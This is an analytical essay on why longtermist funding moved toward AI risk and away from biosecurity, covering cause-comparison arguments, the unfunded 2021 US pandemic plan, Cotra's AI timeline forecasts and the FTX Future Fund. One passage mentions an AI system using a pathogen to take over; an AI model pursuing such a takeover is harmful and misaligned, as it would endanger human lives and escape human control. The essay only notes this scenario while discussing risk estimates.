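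The advantage would shrink as people took the advice. If 130 people moved from AI to biosecurity, AI would have about 970 people and biosecurity about 290, and adding one person would be a proportional increase only about three times as large in biosecurity as in AI. With risks of 25% for AI and 2% for biosecurity, biosecurity would then have to be almost four times as tractable as AI to match it. Cotra limited her claim to the next few people choosing a field.

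When the comparison is this close, individual skills and preferences can decide it. Cotra thought switching out of AI would suit people who doubted their AI work was doing any good, or who had a background in engineering or the physical sciences. It would also suit people who liked technical problems with quick feedback but were a poor fit for machine-learning research. A strong machine-learning researcher would have much less reason to switch.

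Others gave similar advice. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, was confident that generalists looking for their next job should at least strongly consider biosecurity, though he hadn't thought about it at length either. *AIxBio looks pretty bad and it would be great to see more* argues more narrowly that the next three to five entrepreneurial people who are undecided should choose biosecurity. It argues that AI needs specialised skills such as machine learning and diplomacy more than biosecurity does, while biosecurity has a plan and available funding but too few people who can run a large project alone. Bakerlee also puts commitment and judgement ahead of a biology degree.

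These recommendations are not independent of one another. Cotra got her biological risk estimates largely from Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, and Bakerlee works on that team. Snyder-Beattie and Bakerlee know the field's vacancies well but also have a reason to recruit for it. The advice still suggests that by late 2025 a shortage of suitable people was limiting biosecurity more than a shortage of money.

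The forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether the 1–3% in this comparison included biological catastrophes involving AI, and whether it allowed for superintelligent AI arriving soon. Cotra replied that it allowed for short timelines. She guessed that it included people using AI to make weapons, but excluded an AI system using a pathogen to take over. Pandemic defences could also help against such a takeover, so excluding it makes biosecurity look somewhat less valuable than it is.

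Lifland also argued that extinction was too narrow a measure. Work on AI could affect who holds power and how good the future is for those who survive, and he thought there was a general case for working on whatever will shape the future most. Cotra accepted that people who were moved by these considerations and suited to work on them had a much stronger reason to stay in AI. But she thought the great majority of generalists in AI were working on takeover or ordinary misuse, where it was reasonable to compare the chances of catastrophe.

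The philosopher David Thorstad disputed the estimate of biological risk itself. He saw little evidence of existential risk from biology and said he had struggled to get anyone to tell him what they were worried about. This objection matters more to Cotra's conclusion than Lifland's questions do. If the biological risk were 0.1% and the AI risk 25%, biosecurity would have to be about 36 times as tractable as AI for the switch to break even, and its small workforce would no longer be enough to justify switching.

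In reply to Thorstad, Snyder-Beattie gave the example of mirror life, which he would consider an existential risk if humanity were unprepared for it. Thorstad can assess that specific danger, but the example doesn't include a probability, so it can't show whether 1–3% is closer to the truth than 0.1%.

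## The 2021 American pandemic plan and whether biosecurity became less neglected

Longtermist funding for biosecurity may have stayed level after COVID-19 because the field no longer needed it. If governments and large donors had moved into the field, an extra longtermist dollar would have achieved less there, and AI would have looked better by comparison. The American government had the most money to contribute, and in September 2021 it published a plan to spend $65.3 billion.

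### What the plan would have bought

The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) proposed spending over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing budgets. Its main goal was to have a tested vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising the threat, and enough doses for every American within 130. The COVID-19 vaccines had taken a record 314 days, helped by nearly 20 years of earlier research on coronaviruses. Most of the 26 virus families that infect humans are less well understood or harder to control than coronaviruses.

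Before a pandemic, researchers would pick one or more representative viruses from each viral family, find the best proteins for a vaccine to target, test dozens of candidate vaccines in animals and run small human trials. Factories would make ordinary vaccines between pandemics and switch to pandemic vaccines in an emergency, because keeping idle factories in reserve was not feasible. A single office, which the White House called "Mission Control" and compared to the Apollo programme, would manage all the money.

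The White House estimated the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion. A pandemic like that every 20 years would cost an average of $800 billion a year. The plan would have cost $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year, less than half of what the country spent on missile defence.

### What Congress did with it

President Biden first asked for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in Build Back Better, his social and climate spending bill. When the White House published the plan, it lowered the request to a first instalment of $15 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) gives the amounts in two versions of the House bill. The table shows what happened to the funding through the end of 2022.

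| Date | Step | New money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | White House's first request | $30 billion |
| September 2021 | White House's revised request | $15 billion |
| September 2021 | House bill as introduced | $15.8 billion |
| November 2021 | House bill as revised | $3 billion |
| March 2022 | White House's 2023 budget | $88.2 billion over five years |
| December 2022 | Spending law for 2023 | no major new funding |

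The Hill puts the revised bill at about $10 billion because it also counts $7 billion for health departments and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), much of it for needs such as hiring staff and replacing old computer systems.

The Build Back Better bill shrank by 50%, from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, but its funding for pandemic preparedness fell by 81%, compared with 55% for public health infrastructure. The bill never became law, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which took its place in August 2022, did not fund the pandemic plan.

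In September 2021, the journalist Lee Harris explained in *The American Prospect* why preparedness was so easy to cut while COVID-19 was still killing people. The danger was spread so widely that no organised group would punish Democrats for cutting the funding, whereas AARP, which lobbies for older Americans, would protest if they cut benefits. Politicians also get little credit for preventing a crisis. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman who had organised a letter supporting the full $30 billion, told *The Hill* that preparedness had less organised advocacy than other causes.

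Some of the plan's advocates were longtermists. Gabe Bankman-Fried ran Guarding Against Pandemics, and his brother Sam, the founder of FTX, funded it. The group bought advertisements and hired a lobbying firm. In September 2021 it joined the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an Open Philanthropy grantee, and other organisations in a letter asking the Senate for at least $16 billion. The centre's *25 Stakeholder Groups ask Congress to Support the $16 Billion Funding Level* (2021) announced the letter, and the Big Cities Health Coalition's *BCHC and Partners Urge Congress to Support $16 billion in Pandemic Preparedness* lists the signatories.

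In *Guarding Against Pandemics*, an appeal for donations, the group argued that almost no public money was aimed at the next pandemic or at worse ones, despite the huge sums going to COVID-19. It expected that the political opportunity would not last. These longtermists evidently thought they still had to win government money.

The White House asked for more in March 2022. Its *Fact Sheet* (2022) on the 2023 budget lists $40 billion for developing and manufacturing vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment, $28 billion for the CDC and $12.1 billion for the National Institutes of Health. The rest was for drug regulation and foreign aid.

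By then Congress was refusing smaller sums for the pandemic already under way. Earlier in March, House leaders had dropped $15.6 billion for COVID-19 because members disagreed about how to offset the cost (Serebrov, *US spending package, minus extra pandemic funds, in Senate hands*, 2022). In December, a large spending bill raised some budgets, including one for hospital preparedness, but provided no major new money for future pandemics (Axios, *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews*, 2022).

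Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, later blamed fatigue. *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a Founders Pledge guide for donors, cites him as saying that officials were tired of COVID-19 and even less interested in anything bigger. This helps explain why a pandemic could fail to raise spending on preventing the next one, because Congress had already spent enormous sums on the emergency and preparedness looked like more spending on the same problem.

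### Budgets since 2023

In 2023, Congress cancelled nearly $28 billion in unspent pandemic relief as part of the deal to raise the debt ceiling, according to ASA's *COVID-19 Rescissions*. Less than half came from the health department, so the loss to preparedness was smaller than the total. The following year, Congress cancelled another $4.3 billion but raised the budget of the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps develop vaccines, tests and treatments. Inglesby welcomed the increase but told Axios (2024) that the cancellations could do damage.

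Ordinary budgets still grew. 80,000 Hours estimates that American biodefence spending rose from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026. That increase is larger than the yearly cost of the 2021 plan, though inflation accounts for part of it. This estimate is hard to reconcile with Ord's remark that spending on future pandemics did not rise even at first. The two may cover different spending, because a biodefence budget also pays for protection against familiar threats. The *PHEMCE MYB Report* (2026), from the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, describes a national stockpile that has to keep replacing expired anthrax and influenza drugs, along with antidotes to chemical weapons.

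The Trump administration tried to reverse some of this growth. In its 2026 budget request, it argued that states could run public health preparedness more effectively, but Congress rejected nearly all the major health cuts, as CT Mirror (2026) reported. The Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education* puts 2026 discretionary spending for the three departments and related agencies at 0.3% above 2025 and 29.9% above the request. The administration made other cuts without Congress. In August 2025 the health department cancelled a group of projects on mRNA vaccines, a technology central to the 2021 plan. For 2027 the administration has requested $3.337 billion for ASPR, about 10% less than in 2026, according to NACCHO, an association of local health officials.

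American support for preparedness abroad has fallen further short of Biden's proposals. Another White House *Fact Sheet* (2022) describes a request for $4.75 billion to set up what became the Pandemic Fund, a World Bank fund that helps countries prepare for outbreaks. Biden also wanted $500 million over five years for the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which finances vaccine development. For 2026, Congress provided $615.6 million for all global health security, including contributions to both organisations. Health Policy Watch's *$9.42 Billion for Global Health as US Foreign Aid Bill Passes* reports that this was about 12% less than in 2025. Congress also allowed up to $200 million to respond to an international emergency, according to Devex.

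Other governments did build new institutions. The European Union set up a health emergency authority in 2021, and Britain published a new biological security strategy in 2023. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 without the United States, leaving the rules for sharing pathogen samples to later negotiations. The agreement requires governments to prepare for pandemics but does not itself allocate money for this.

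In July 2026 American health agencies estimated that they would need another $66.9 billion through 2031 to develop and maintain vaccines, drugs and other countermeasures, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). This is slightly more than the whole 2021 plan, but for a different mix of work. In CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*, Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations saw no cohesive plan in the agencies' budget and thought responsibility was spread across too many agencies, a problem Mission Control was supposed to solve.

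### Three kinds of neglect

More biodefence spending does not necessarily make a longtermist's money less useful. Governments can spend heavily on pandemics in general while neglecting engineered ones that could kill most people. They can also neglect defences that work against any pathogen, such as good respirators and clean indoor air, which protect people before anyone has identified the disease.

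The 2021 plan priced each of its goals, so it's possible to estimate how much each kind of work would have received.

| Kind of work | Parts of the plan | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics in general | Vaccines, drugs, tests, monitoring, health systems, supplies, regulation and management | $57.1 billion | 87.4% |
| Defences against any pathogen | Early warning, protective equipment and safer buildings | $6.2 billion | 9.5% |
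| Engineered worst cases | Laboratory safety, biosecurity and deterrence of biological weapons | $2.0 billion | 3.1% |

The last two rows are generous. The $2.0 billion in the last row also covers ordinary laboratory accidents. In the row above it, the White House wanted to sequence waste water to find viruses closely related to known human pathogens, an approach that could miss an agent unlike any known one.

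Vaccines, drugs and tests are the hardest to classify. The White House wanted them to work against any virus family, and counting them as defences against any pathogen would raise the share for such defences to 72%. But researchers would still have to identify the virus and adapt a product to it, and mirror bacteria would fall outside the plan's virus families. Even if everything went well, the public would have to survive more than three months without a vaccine.

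Later proposals had similar priorities. The 2023 budget set aside $1.8 billion for biosafety and biosecurity, 2% of its pandemic preparedness funding. It mentioned ventilation and detection methods that work for any pathogen, but didn't specify separate amounts for them. In the scaled-down House bill of November 2021, biosafety was only one of several permitted uses for the two largest preparedness items.

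Congress never funded the plan, so it is harder to tell how the actual increase in biodefence spending was divided. If the $10 billion rise in yearly spending had followed the plan's proportions, about $950 million a year would have gone to defences against any pathogen and $310 million to defences against worst-case engineered pathogens. Both figures are probably too high, because much of the existing budget maintains stockpiles against known threats. Still, $310 million is ten times what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in 2024. A small share of government spending could crowd out philanthropy if it paid for the same projects.

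People who work in biosecurity disagree about how much general spending protects against the worst cases. Franz and Alexanian interviewed more than a dozen of them anonymously for 80,000 Hours. One argued that the same systems respond to small and large outbreaks, and that a large outbreak is most likely to start as a small one that wasn't contained. If so, longtermists should count most general spending as protection against the worst cases. Another dismissed gradual improvements such as hiring more doctors and preferred measures that would stop a particular threat from killing billions. A third warned against relying mainly on vaccines and drugs, partly because COVID-19 had shown that they may not stop transmission.

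The first argument fails in an example from 80,000 Hours, in which someone releases ten diseases as infectious as measles, each with a three-month incubation period and the fatality rate of Ebola. Almost everyone would be infected before the first symptoms appeared, so nobody would notice the outbreak while it was small enough to contain, and a vaccine programme that began when the first patients fell ill would be months too late. The argument is much stronger for natural pandemics and most accidents.

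One of the experts also doubted that governments would pay for defences they might never use. In this person's experience, even measures with proven health benefits struggle to get funding unless they pay for themselves and give officials regular results to report. That would leave the most unusual defences against worst-case scenarios to philanthropists, whatever happened to the rest of the budget.

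#### How much crowding could matter

If returns are logarithmic, as 80,000 Hours assumes, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to existing spending. An increase from $17 billion to $27 billion would make the next dollar 37% less valuable, which is a rough limit on the effect. The loss would be smaller for work that governments had ignored.

By the same rule, an extra dollar for AI risk would have become about 76% less valuable between 2019 and 2024 if nothing else had changed, because effective altruist funding for it rose by a factor of about 4.2. The percentages are not precise, since the AI figure leaves out other funders and the biodefence figure leaves out other countries. But a funder who cared only about neglectedness would have had more reason to move money from AI to biosecurity than the other way round. Crowding in biosecurity could have contributed to AI's lead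 only if something else also made AI work look much more valuable.

### What longtermists thought at the time

Some longtermists expected others to take over biosecurity work. In *Should recent events make us more or less concerned about biorisk?* (March 2020), Linch called COVID-19 a "warning shot" that would make governments, large donors and talented young people much more concerned about pandemics, and tentatively concluded that effective altruists should worry less about future biological risk.

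Commenters who replied anticipated much of what followed. Will Bradshaw thought the new interest could easily fade within a few years, and worried that people rushing to tackle natural pandemics would overlook engineered ones. Another commenter drew the opposite career advice from the same forecast, arguing that more public interest would create more jobs in biosecurity and that effective altruists would still be unusual in caring about the least likely and most destructive cases.

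SoGive, which advises donors on charities, tested the idea that summer by interviewing people at four organisations that worked on existential biological risks. It had expected COVID-19 to make the field more crowded and donations less useful. It found little change in donors' willingness to fund this work and concluded that biosecurity was, if anything, slightly more attractive than before.

The answers from the four organisations were similar but not identical:

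- Joan Rohlfing of the Nuclear Threat Initiative had seen large pledges from donors such as Bill Gates, but feared that they would concentrate on natural outbreaks.
- Catherine Rhodes of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk expected a window of perhaps three to five years in which governments might act. She gave about a 20% chance that the world would handle future pandemics better.
- Megan Palmer of Stanford University had not noticed more donations. She expected governments to prepare too narrowly for whatever had happened most recently, as they had after the anthrax attacks.
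- Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins centre had seen a modest increase in donors, mostly from within effective altruism, and expected governments to keep underinvesting in existential threats.

These organisations had an obvious reason to say they still needed money. SoGive was also more optimistic than they were about governments, and thought government funding might last long enough to become hard to cut. The American record since then partly supports both sides. Biodefence budgets grew and lasted, but the large new investment never came, and the plans for it allocated little to worst-case engineered pandemics.

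Advisers still called biosecurity neglected. In 2020, 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* argued that existing biodefence and public health work often overlooked global catastrophes. After the FTX collapse, Founders Pledge said society's spending was still "misallocated" even after COVID-19, and reported that traditional philanthropists were tired of pandemics too.

Few named statements from 2020 to 2023 take either side on whether biosecurity became less neglected, and it is hard to find a longtermist funder who cited government spending as a reason to give biosecurity less priority. A funder could have made that judgement privately, but public behaviour suggests otherwise. Longtermists paid for lobbying to secure government money, members of the movement rated biosecurity higher in 2022 than in 2020, and Open Philanthropy's grants stayed roughly level.

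The timing also fits this explanation poorly. Anyone who held back in 2020 because they expected governments to pay had good reason to reconsider by December 2022, when Congress had turned down both the plan and the larger budget request. Yet Coefficient Giving committed only $30 million to biosecurity in 2024. Its biosecurity funding more than doubled the next year, which could be a late response, but Coefficient Giving does not list governments' failure to pay among its main reasons for expanding.

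## AI forecasts after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

If crowding in biosecurity did not cause the gap, work on AI must have come to look more valuable. An obvious possible reason is a change in forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. When Open Philanthropy made AI a major priority in 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. His colleague Ajeya Cotra investigated the question at much greater length in 2020, and by 2022 her best guess for the arrival date was about ten years sooner than it had been in 2020.

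### Cotra's forecasts

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her report estimates when somebody will be able to afford the computing needed to train such a system. As she explained to Filan (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she began with the human brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith estimated performs about 10^15 simple operations a second. She assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large, mainly because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than evolution's. Larger models need more training examples, and each example takes more computing if the model must work for an hour before learning whether it succeeded than if it only has to guess the next word. Cotra then projected how quickly computing would get cheaper, how quickly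 better algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much companies would spend.

The amount of computation needed to train transformative AI was extremely uncertain. Cotra made six estimates, which she called anchors. Three assumed a model of roughly brain size and ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 operations. The lowest of the six, 10^24, is what a brain performs in its first 30 years. The highest adds up the activity of every ancestral nervous system over more than a billion years of evolution. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in mid-2020, took about 10^23 operations to train. Cotra combined the anchors in a weighted average and told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she also reserved 10% for the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

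Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050. Summaries of her report differ by a few years. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives about a 50% chance by 2055 and an 80% chance by 2100. Cotra published new personal estimates in mid-2022.

| | Cotra in 2020 | Cotra in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance by 2050 | 50% | 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

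Her main reason for the change was that she had required too much of the AI system she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because much faster AI research would soon produce the other abilities. Such a system might learn mostly from short programming tasks, which made her lower estimates of the computing needed to train it more plausible. She also expected profits from early systems to attract more investment, and found that she had underestimated how much computing a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten.

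Only part of Cotra's revision came from watching AI improve. Deep learning had kept getting better with scale when it could have stalled, and progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted. But she could have lowered her bar for transformative AI and corrected her estimate of computing prices in 2020, without seeing any new system.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra had still made a large mistake about algorithms. She had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Relying mainly on one study of image recognition, she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year; later data suggested about 200%. John Crox, who reviewed a successor to Cotra's model in 2025, found that computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had been growing 10.7-fold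 a year, while the forecasters had expected 3.6-fold growth.

If a transformative model needs 10^35 operations, it needs a trillion times as many as GPT-3. Starting in 2020, steady growth of 3.6-fold a year would reach that level in about 22 years, or 2042, while the corrected rate of 10.7-fold would reach it in about 12, or 2032. Crox put the newer figures into the successor model, built by the researcher Tom Davidson, and got 2030. That date is also only a forecast, and it depends on the same guesses about how much computing is enough.

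### What GPT-3 and ChatGPT changed

Cotra began her report in May 2019, before GPT-3 appeared, and had mostly finished it by July 2020. GPT-3 therefore didn't prompt the report, but it gave people a large model to compare with a brain. Karnofsky wrote that GPT-3 was a bit smaller than a mouse brain by Cotra's measure, yet its writing was somewhat like that of a person who spends no more than a second of thought on each word. By his account, models would have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 to be in the range of a human brain. Before 2020, he added, even large models had been closer in size to honeybee brains.

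This comparison had little visible effect on public forecasts at first. On Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions, the expected date of general AI moved later throughout 2021. In about December 2021 it began to move earlier, and it did so rapidly through 2022 and 2023. The reversal began about 18 months after GPT-3's release and a year before ChatGPT's, so neither release caused it by itself.

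*Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reports that by March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Metaculus members expected "weakly general AI" in a little over two years and general AI by a more demanding definition in about ten. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives January 2026 for the weaker milestone, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. ChatGPT may have sped up the shift to earlier dates, but forecasters had already been revising their predictions for almost a year when it appeared.

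Some experts had predicted something like ChatGPT years in advance. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 experts thought AI would probably be writing high school history essays in 2023. ChatGPT arrived on schedule for anyone who had accepted that forecast, so it gave them no reason to expect later milestones sooner. But the experts had also been 90% sure that AI would by then have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds, and it had not. The article's author was less impressed with the experts' forecasts after a second survey in 2022.

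Experts also did not agree on a date for advanced AI when they had more time to think, so a funder who wanted to follow them would have had to choose among them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a forecasting tournament between specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-range political and economic questions. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the specialists grew by 35%.

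ChatGPT probably changed the audience for the forecasts more than the forecasts themselves. Cotra had told Filan that a good case for transformative AI within 10 to 20 years mattered for persuasion as well as for decisions. Without one, she said, Open Philanthropy would struggle to bring in the people it wanted to work on the problem. After ChatGPT, anyone could try a capable system. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, at about the time the American and British governments began to take an intense interest in AI risk.

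In a reply to *In the last 2 years, what surprising ideas has EA championed* (Young, 2024), Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy, wrote that longtermism now felt antiquated and that people had abandoned it to deal with AI risk "within the next ten years". He attributed much of this change to the pause letter and the FTX bankruptcy, though he thought the move towards AI was already well under way in 2022. Sarah Levin replied that almost every idea in the letter would have been familiar to an effective altruist in 2014.

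### How an earlier date raises AI's priority

Expecting transformative AI sooner can make work on AI risk more urgent, even if the estimated risk stays the same. Someone who expects a 10% chance of catastrophe whenever transformative AI arrives has more reason to work on the problem now if they think it will arrive soon, because today's work is most useful for systems that resemble today's and are built by companies that already exist.

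Cotra told Filan that if Open Philanthropy had found no plausible case for transformative AI within 30 years, it would have talked much less about AI and put more into slow, general investments, such as reaching high school students, influencing political parties or teaching the principles of rationality and effective altruism. It would have been trying to reach the parents of future AI researchers. With a considerable chance of transformative AI in 10 to 20 years, a funder can guess which institutions will build it and what kind of model they will use, then pay for research on those models and advice aimed at those institutions.

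A hypothetical example shows how much Cotra's revision could matter. Suppose that present work can only prevent catastrophes before 2036, because later ones will involve technology nobody can foresee, and that the arrival of transformative AI brings a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for biology, spread evenly over a century, gives a risk of about 0.5% over 15 years.

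| | With Cotra's 2020 forecast | With her 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of transformative AI by 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2036 | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Chance of biological catastrophe by 2036 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI risk ÷ biological risk | 3 | 7 |

If doubling the spending in either field removes the same share of its risk, money does the most good when it is divided in proportion to the risks. The revision would then raise the best ratio of AI to biosecurity spending from three to seven. The movement's leaders wanted a ratio close to three in 2020, and Coefficient Giving's ratio in 2024 was 5.6. A change in timelines as large as the one Cotra reported could therefore, in principle, account for the whole shift.

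The agreement is partly luck, because the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Timelines matter most to people who think their work goes out of date quickly. If present work can prevent catastrophes until 2050, AI's chance of causing one rises only from 5% to 6%, while biology's is about 1%, so the best ratio of AI to biosecurity funding rises from five to six. Someone who took this longer view would have wanted far more money for AI in 2020 than it was getting, and would have had little reason to change their mind in 2022.

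Having real systems to study also affects tractability. If experiments on capable models meant that doubling AI spending removed twice as much of the risk, the ratio of seven in the example would become 14. But if advanced AI arrives early, the work has less time to have an effect. A university programme that needs ten years to train its first researchers is little use against a system that arrives in five.

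### Did the forecasts move money and opinion?

*Biological Anchors*, a review of Cotra's report, says that Open Philanthropy requested the report and that it was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Cotra's job combined this forecasting with comparing causes. In early 2021 she was also trying to work out how much existential risk the last longtermist dollar could prevent, as she wrote in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session.

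Cotra's report mostly confirmed what Open Philanthropy already believed. She told Filan that, before she did the research, the organization had been acting on the view that transformative AI was plausible within 10 to 20 years. When she released the report in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

The strongest evidence against a direct effect on funding comes from Cotra's 2022 revision, which moved her AI forecast earlier. She wrote that, in theory, the change should lead Open Philanthropy to give AI more money relative to areas such as biological risk. In practice it did not change the budget, because Open Philanthropy already lacked the people to find and assess as many AI grants as it wanted to make. She thought the most likely effect on her own behaviour was that she would stress the urgency more forcefully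 when recruiting people for AI safety and policy.

Shorter timelines would then affect spending only after a delay, because more urgent recruiting produces more researchers, who start organisations that can absorb large grants a few years later. Coefficient Giving's large increases in AI spending came between 2024 and 2026, which roughly fits that delay, since forecasts began to fall in 2022. But the 2016 decision could also explain the timing, because it too had left Open Philanthropy wanting to fund more than it could find. Forecasts of earlier AI may have sped up growth that was already coming.

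The timing of the forecasts explains members' opinions less well. By the time of the 2022 EA Survey, Metaculus forecasts had been getting earlier for about a year and Cotra had published her revision, yet members still rated AI and biosecurity about evenly. A gap appeared only in the 2024 survey. Opinions can change faster than budgets, so if members had been following the forecasts closely, the gap should have appeared by 2022. They may have paid more attention to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they could use. AI's average rating had also been rising since 2015, long before the forecasts moved.

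Earlier forecast dates for advanced AI can explain why AI gained on biosecurity, but not why biosecurity funding stayed level while Open Philanthropy's total giving grew. Explaining the level funding requires a further assumption, such as that short timelines make pandemic defences less valuable.

### Forecasts and visible progress since 2025

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving listed shorter timelines first among its reasons for urgency. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking said their own timelines had shortened because of rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of AI agents that write software, revenue growth at AI companies and daily use of the technology. In 2025, Claire Zabel had started a team at Coefficient Giving to plan for transformative AI within a few years. The other AI teams hedge across a range of dates, and the head of grantmaking thought most of the work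 was "worth doing even under long timelines".

This is direct testimony from the largest funder, though it explains the recent increases better than the gap that had opened by 2024. If forecasts drove giving, giving should also have slowed when the forecast dates moved later. But it kept growing between August 2025 and July 2026, while Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI moved later. Over a longer period, the evidence from the site's two questions is more mixed. The March 2023 dates below are approximate, and the 2026 dates come from Metaculus's list of questions.

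| Metaculus question | March 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | mid-2025, just over two years away | August 2028, just over two years away |
| General AI | about 2033, ten years away | October 2032, six years away |

For more than three years, the weaker milestone stayed the same number of years away, while the forecast date for the stronger one barely changed, so it came closer. Metaculus questions have strict criteria, so members can think AI is advancing quickly but still expect one of the required tests to delay a question's resolution. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) also had reason to discount the site. It examined Metaculus's record on AI questions and found that the forecasts were only slightly better than chance, although most of them came due before or very soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

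Forecasters close to the field also lengthened their timelines in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, lowered the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15% after OpenAI released GPT-5, partly because the researcher suspected that OpenAI was getting weak returns from training larger base models. Coefficient Giving's AI commitments still more than doubled that year.

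In 2026 several of these forecasters moved their dates earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts an AI as an automated coder if its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Eli Lifland moved his date by a similar amount. In a later AI Futures Project update, the forecasters shortened their timelines slightly again and were somewhat more confident. In the discussion of the Q1 update, the forecaster who had moved to later dates after GPT-5 said they again expected faster progress.

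Cotra also came to think she had underestimated AI progress. In 80,000 Hours' *Ajeya Cotra transformative AI crunch time*, she expected AI to beat the best human experts at any remote task probably in the early 2030s, and said her timelines were longer than those of people who expect AI to match humans at everything by 2030. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she reported that her January predictions about software engineering already felt much too conservative.

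A much larger panel is not convinced that transformative AI is close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. To qualify, the AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That is harder than automating programming, so the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree by less than the 22 years between their dates suggests.

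The panel's median also matches Cotra's from 2020, when she still gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036. She told Filan that the most important question for Open Philanthropy was whether there was a compelling case that the chance within 10 to 20 years was in the tens of percent. A funder that accepts that case might ignore later changes in forecasts, since it has little reason to cancel grants when the median moves from 2028 to 2030. Cotra herself was unsure in 2022 how much her decisions should change as her estimates moved within their usual range.

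Visible progress in AI is the main alternative to forecasts as an explanation for the recent growth. Donors can notice the developments that shortened Coefficient Giving's timelines without reading a forecast. Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early 2026, nine months after its release. Growth like that makes transformative AI seem nearer, but it also makes AI a bigger political and commercial issue regardless of when transformative AI arrives. Coefficient Giving also expects new donors, which would be a reason to expand even if everyone's timelines lengthened by ten years.

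Forecasts and visible progress usually move together, so their effects on funding are hard to separate. They briefly diverged in 2025, when AI companies' revenue kept growing but some well-informed forecasters pushed their predicted dates back. Coefficient Giving still increased its AI funding, which suggests that visible progress predicts funders' decisions better than forecasts do. But grants can take a year or two to arrange, so some of the money committed in 2025 may have been a response to the much earlier dates that forecasters were giving in 2023.

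## The FTX collapse and dependence on a few funders

The loss of a large donor might explain why biosecurity funding stayed level, which shorter AI timelines don't explain. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, became one of the biggest longtermist donors, and his main fund gave more to biosecurity than to AI. FTX went bankrupt that November.

### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Nick Beckstead, Karnofsky's former colleague at Open Philanthropy, ran it with MacAskill and three others. They planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion, according to *Future Fund*, an article on the EA Forum. By the end of June they had reported 262 grants and investments worth $132 million.

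The fund's staff picked some grants themselves and found others through an open call, which drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks. The fund also gave over 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

| Source of the grants | AI | Biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
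| Staff | $5 million (1 grant) | $18 million (3 grants) |
| Open call | $5 million (15 grants) | $12 million (16 grants) |
| Regranting programme | $11 million (60 grants) | $1 million (11 grants) |
| Total, as reported | $20 million (76 grants) | $30 million (30 grants) |

Because of rounding, the rows don't add up exactly. The right-hand column also overstates biosecurity somewhat, since it includes work on recovering from other kinds of catastrophe.

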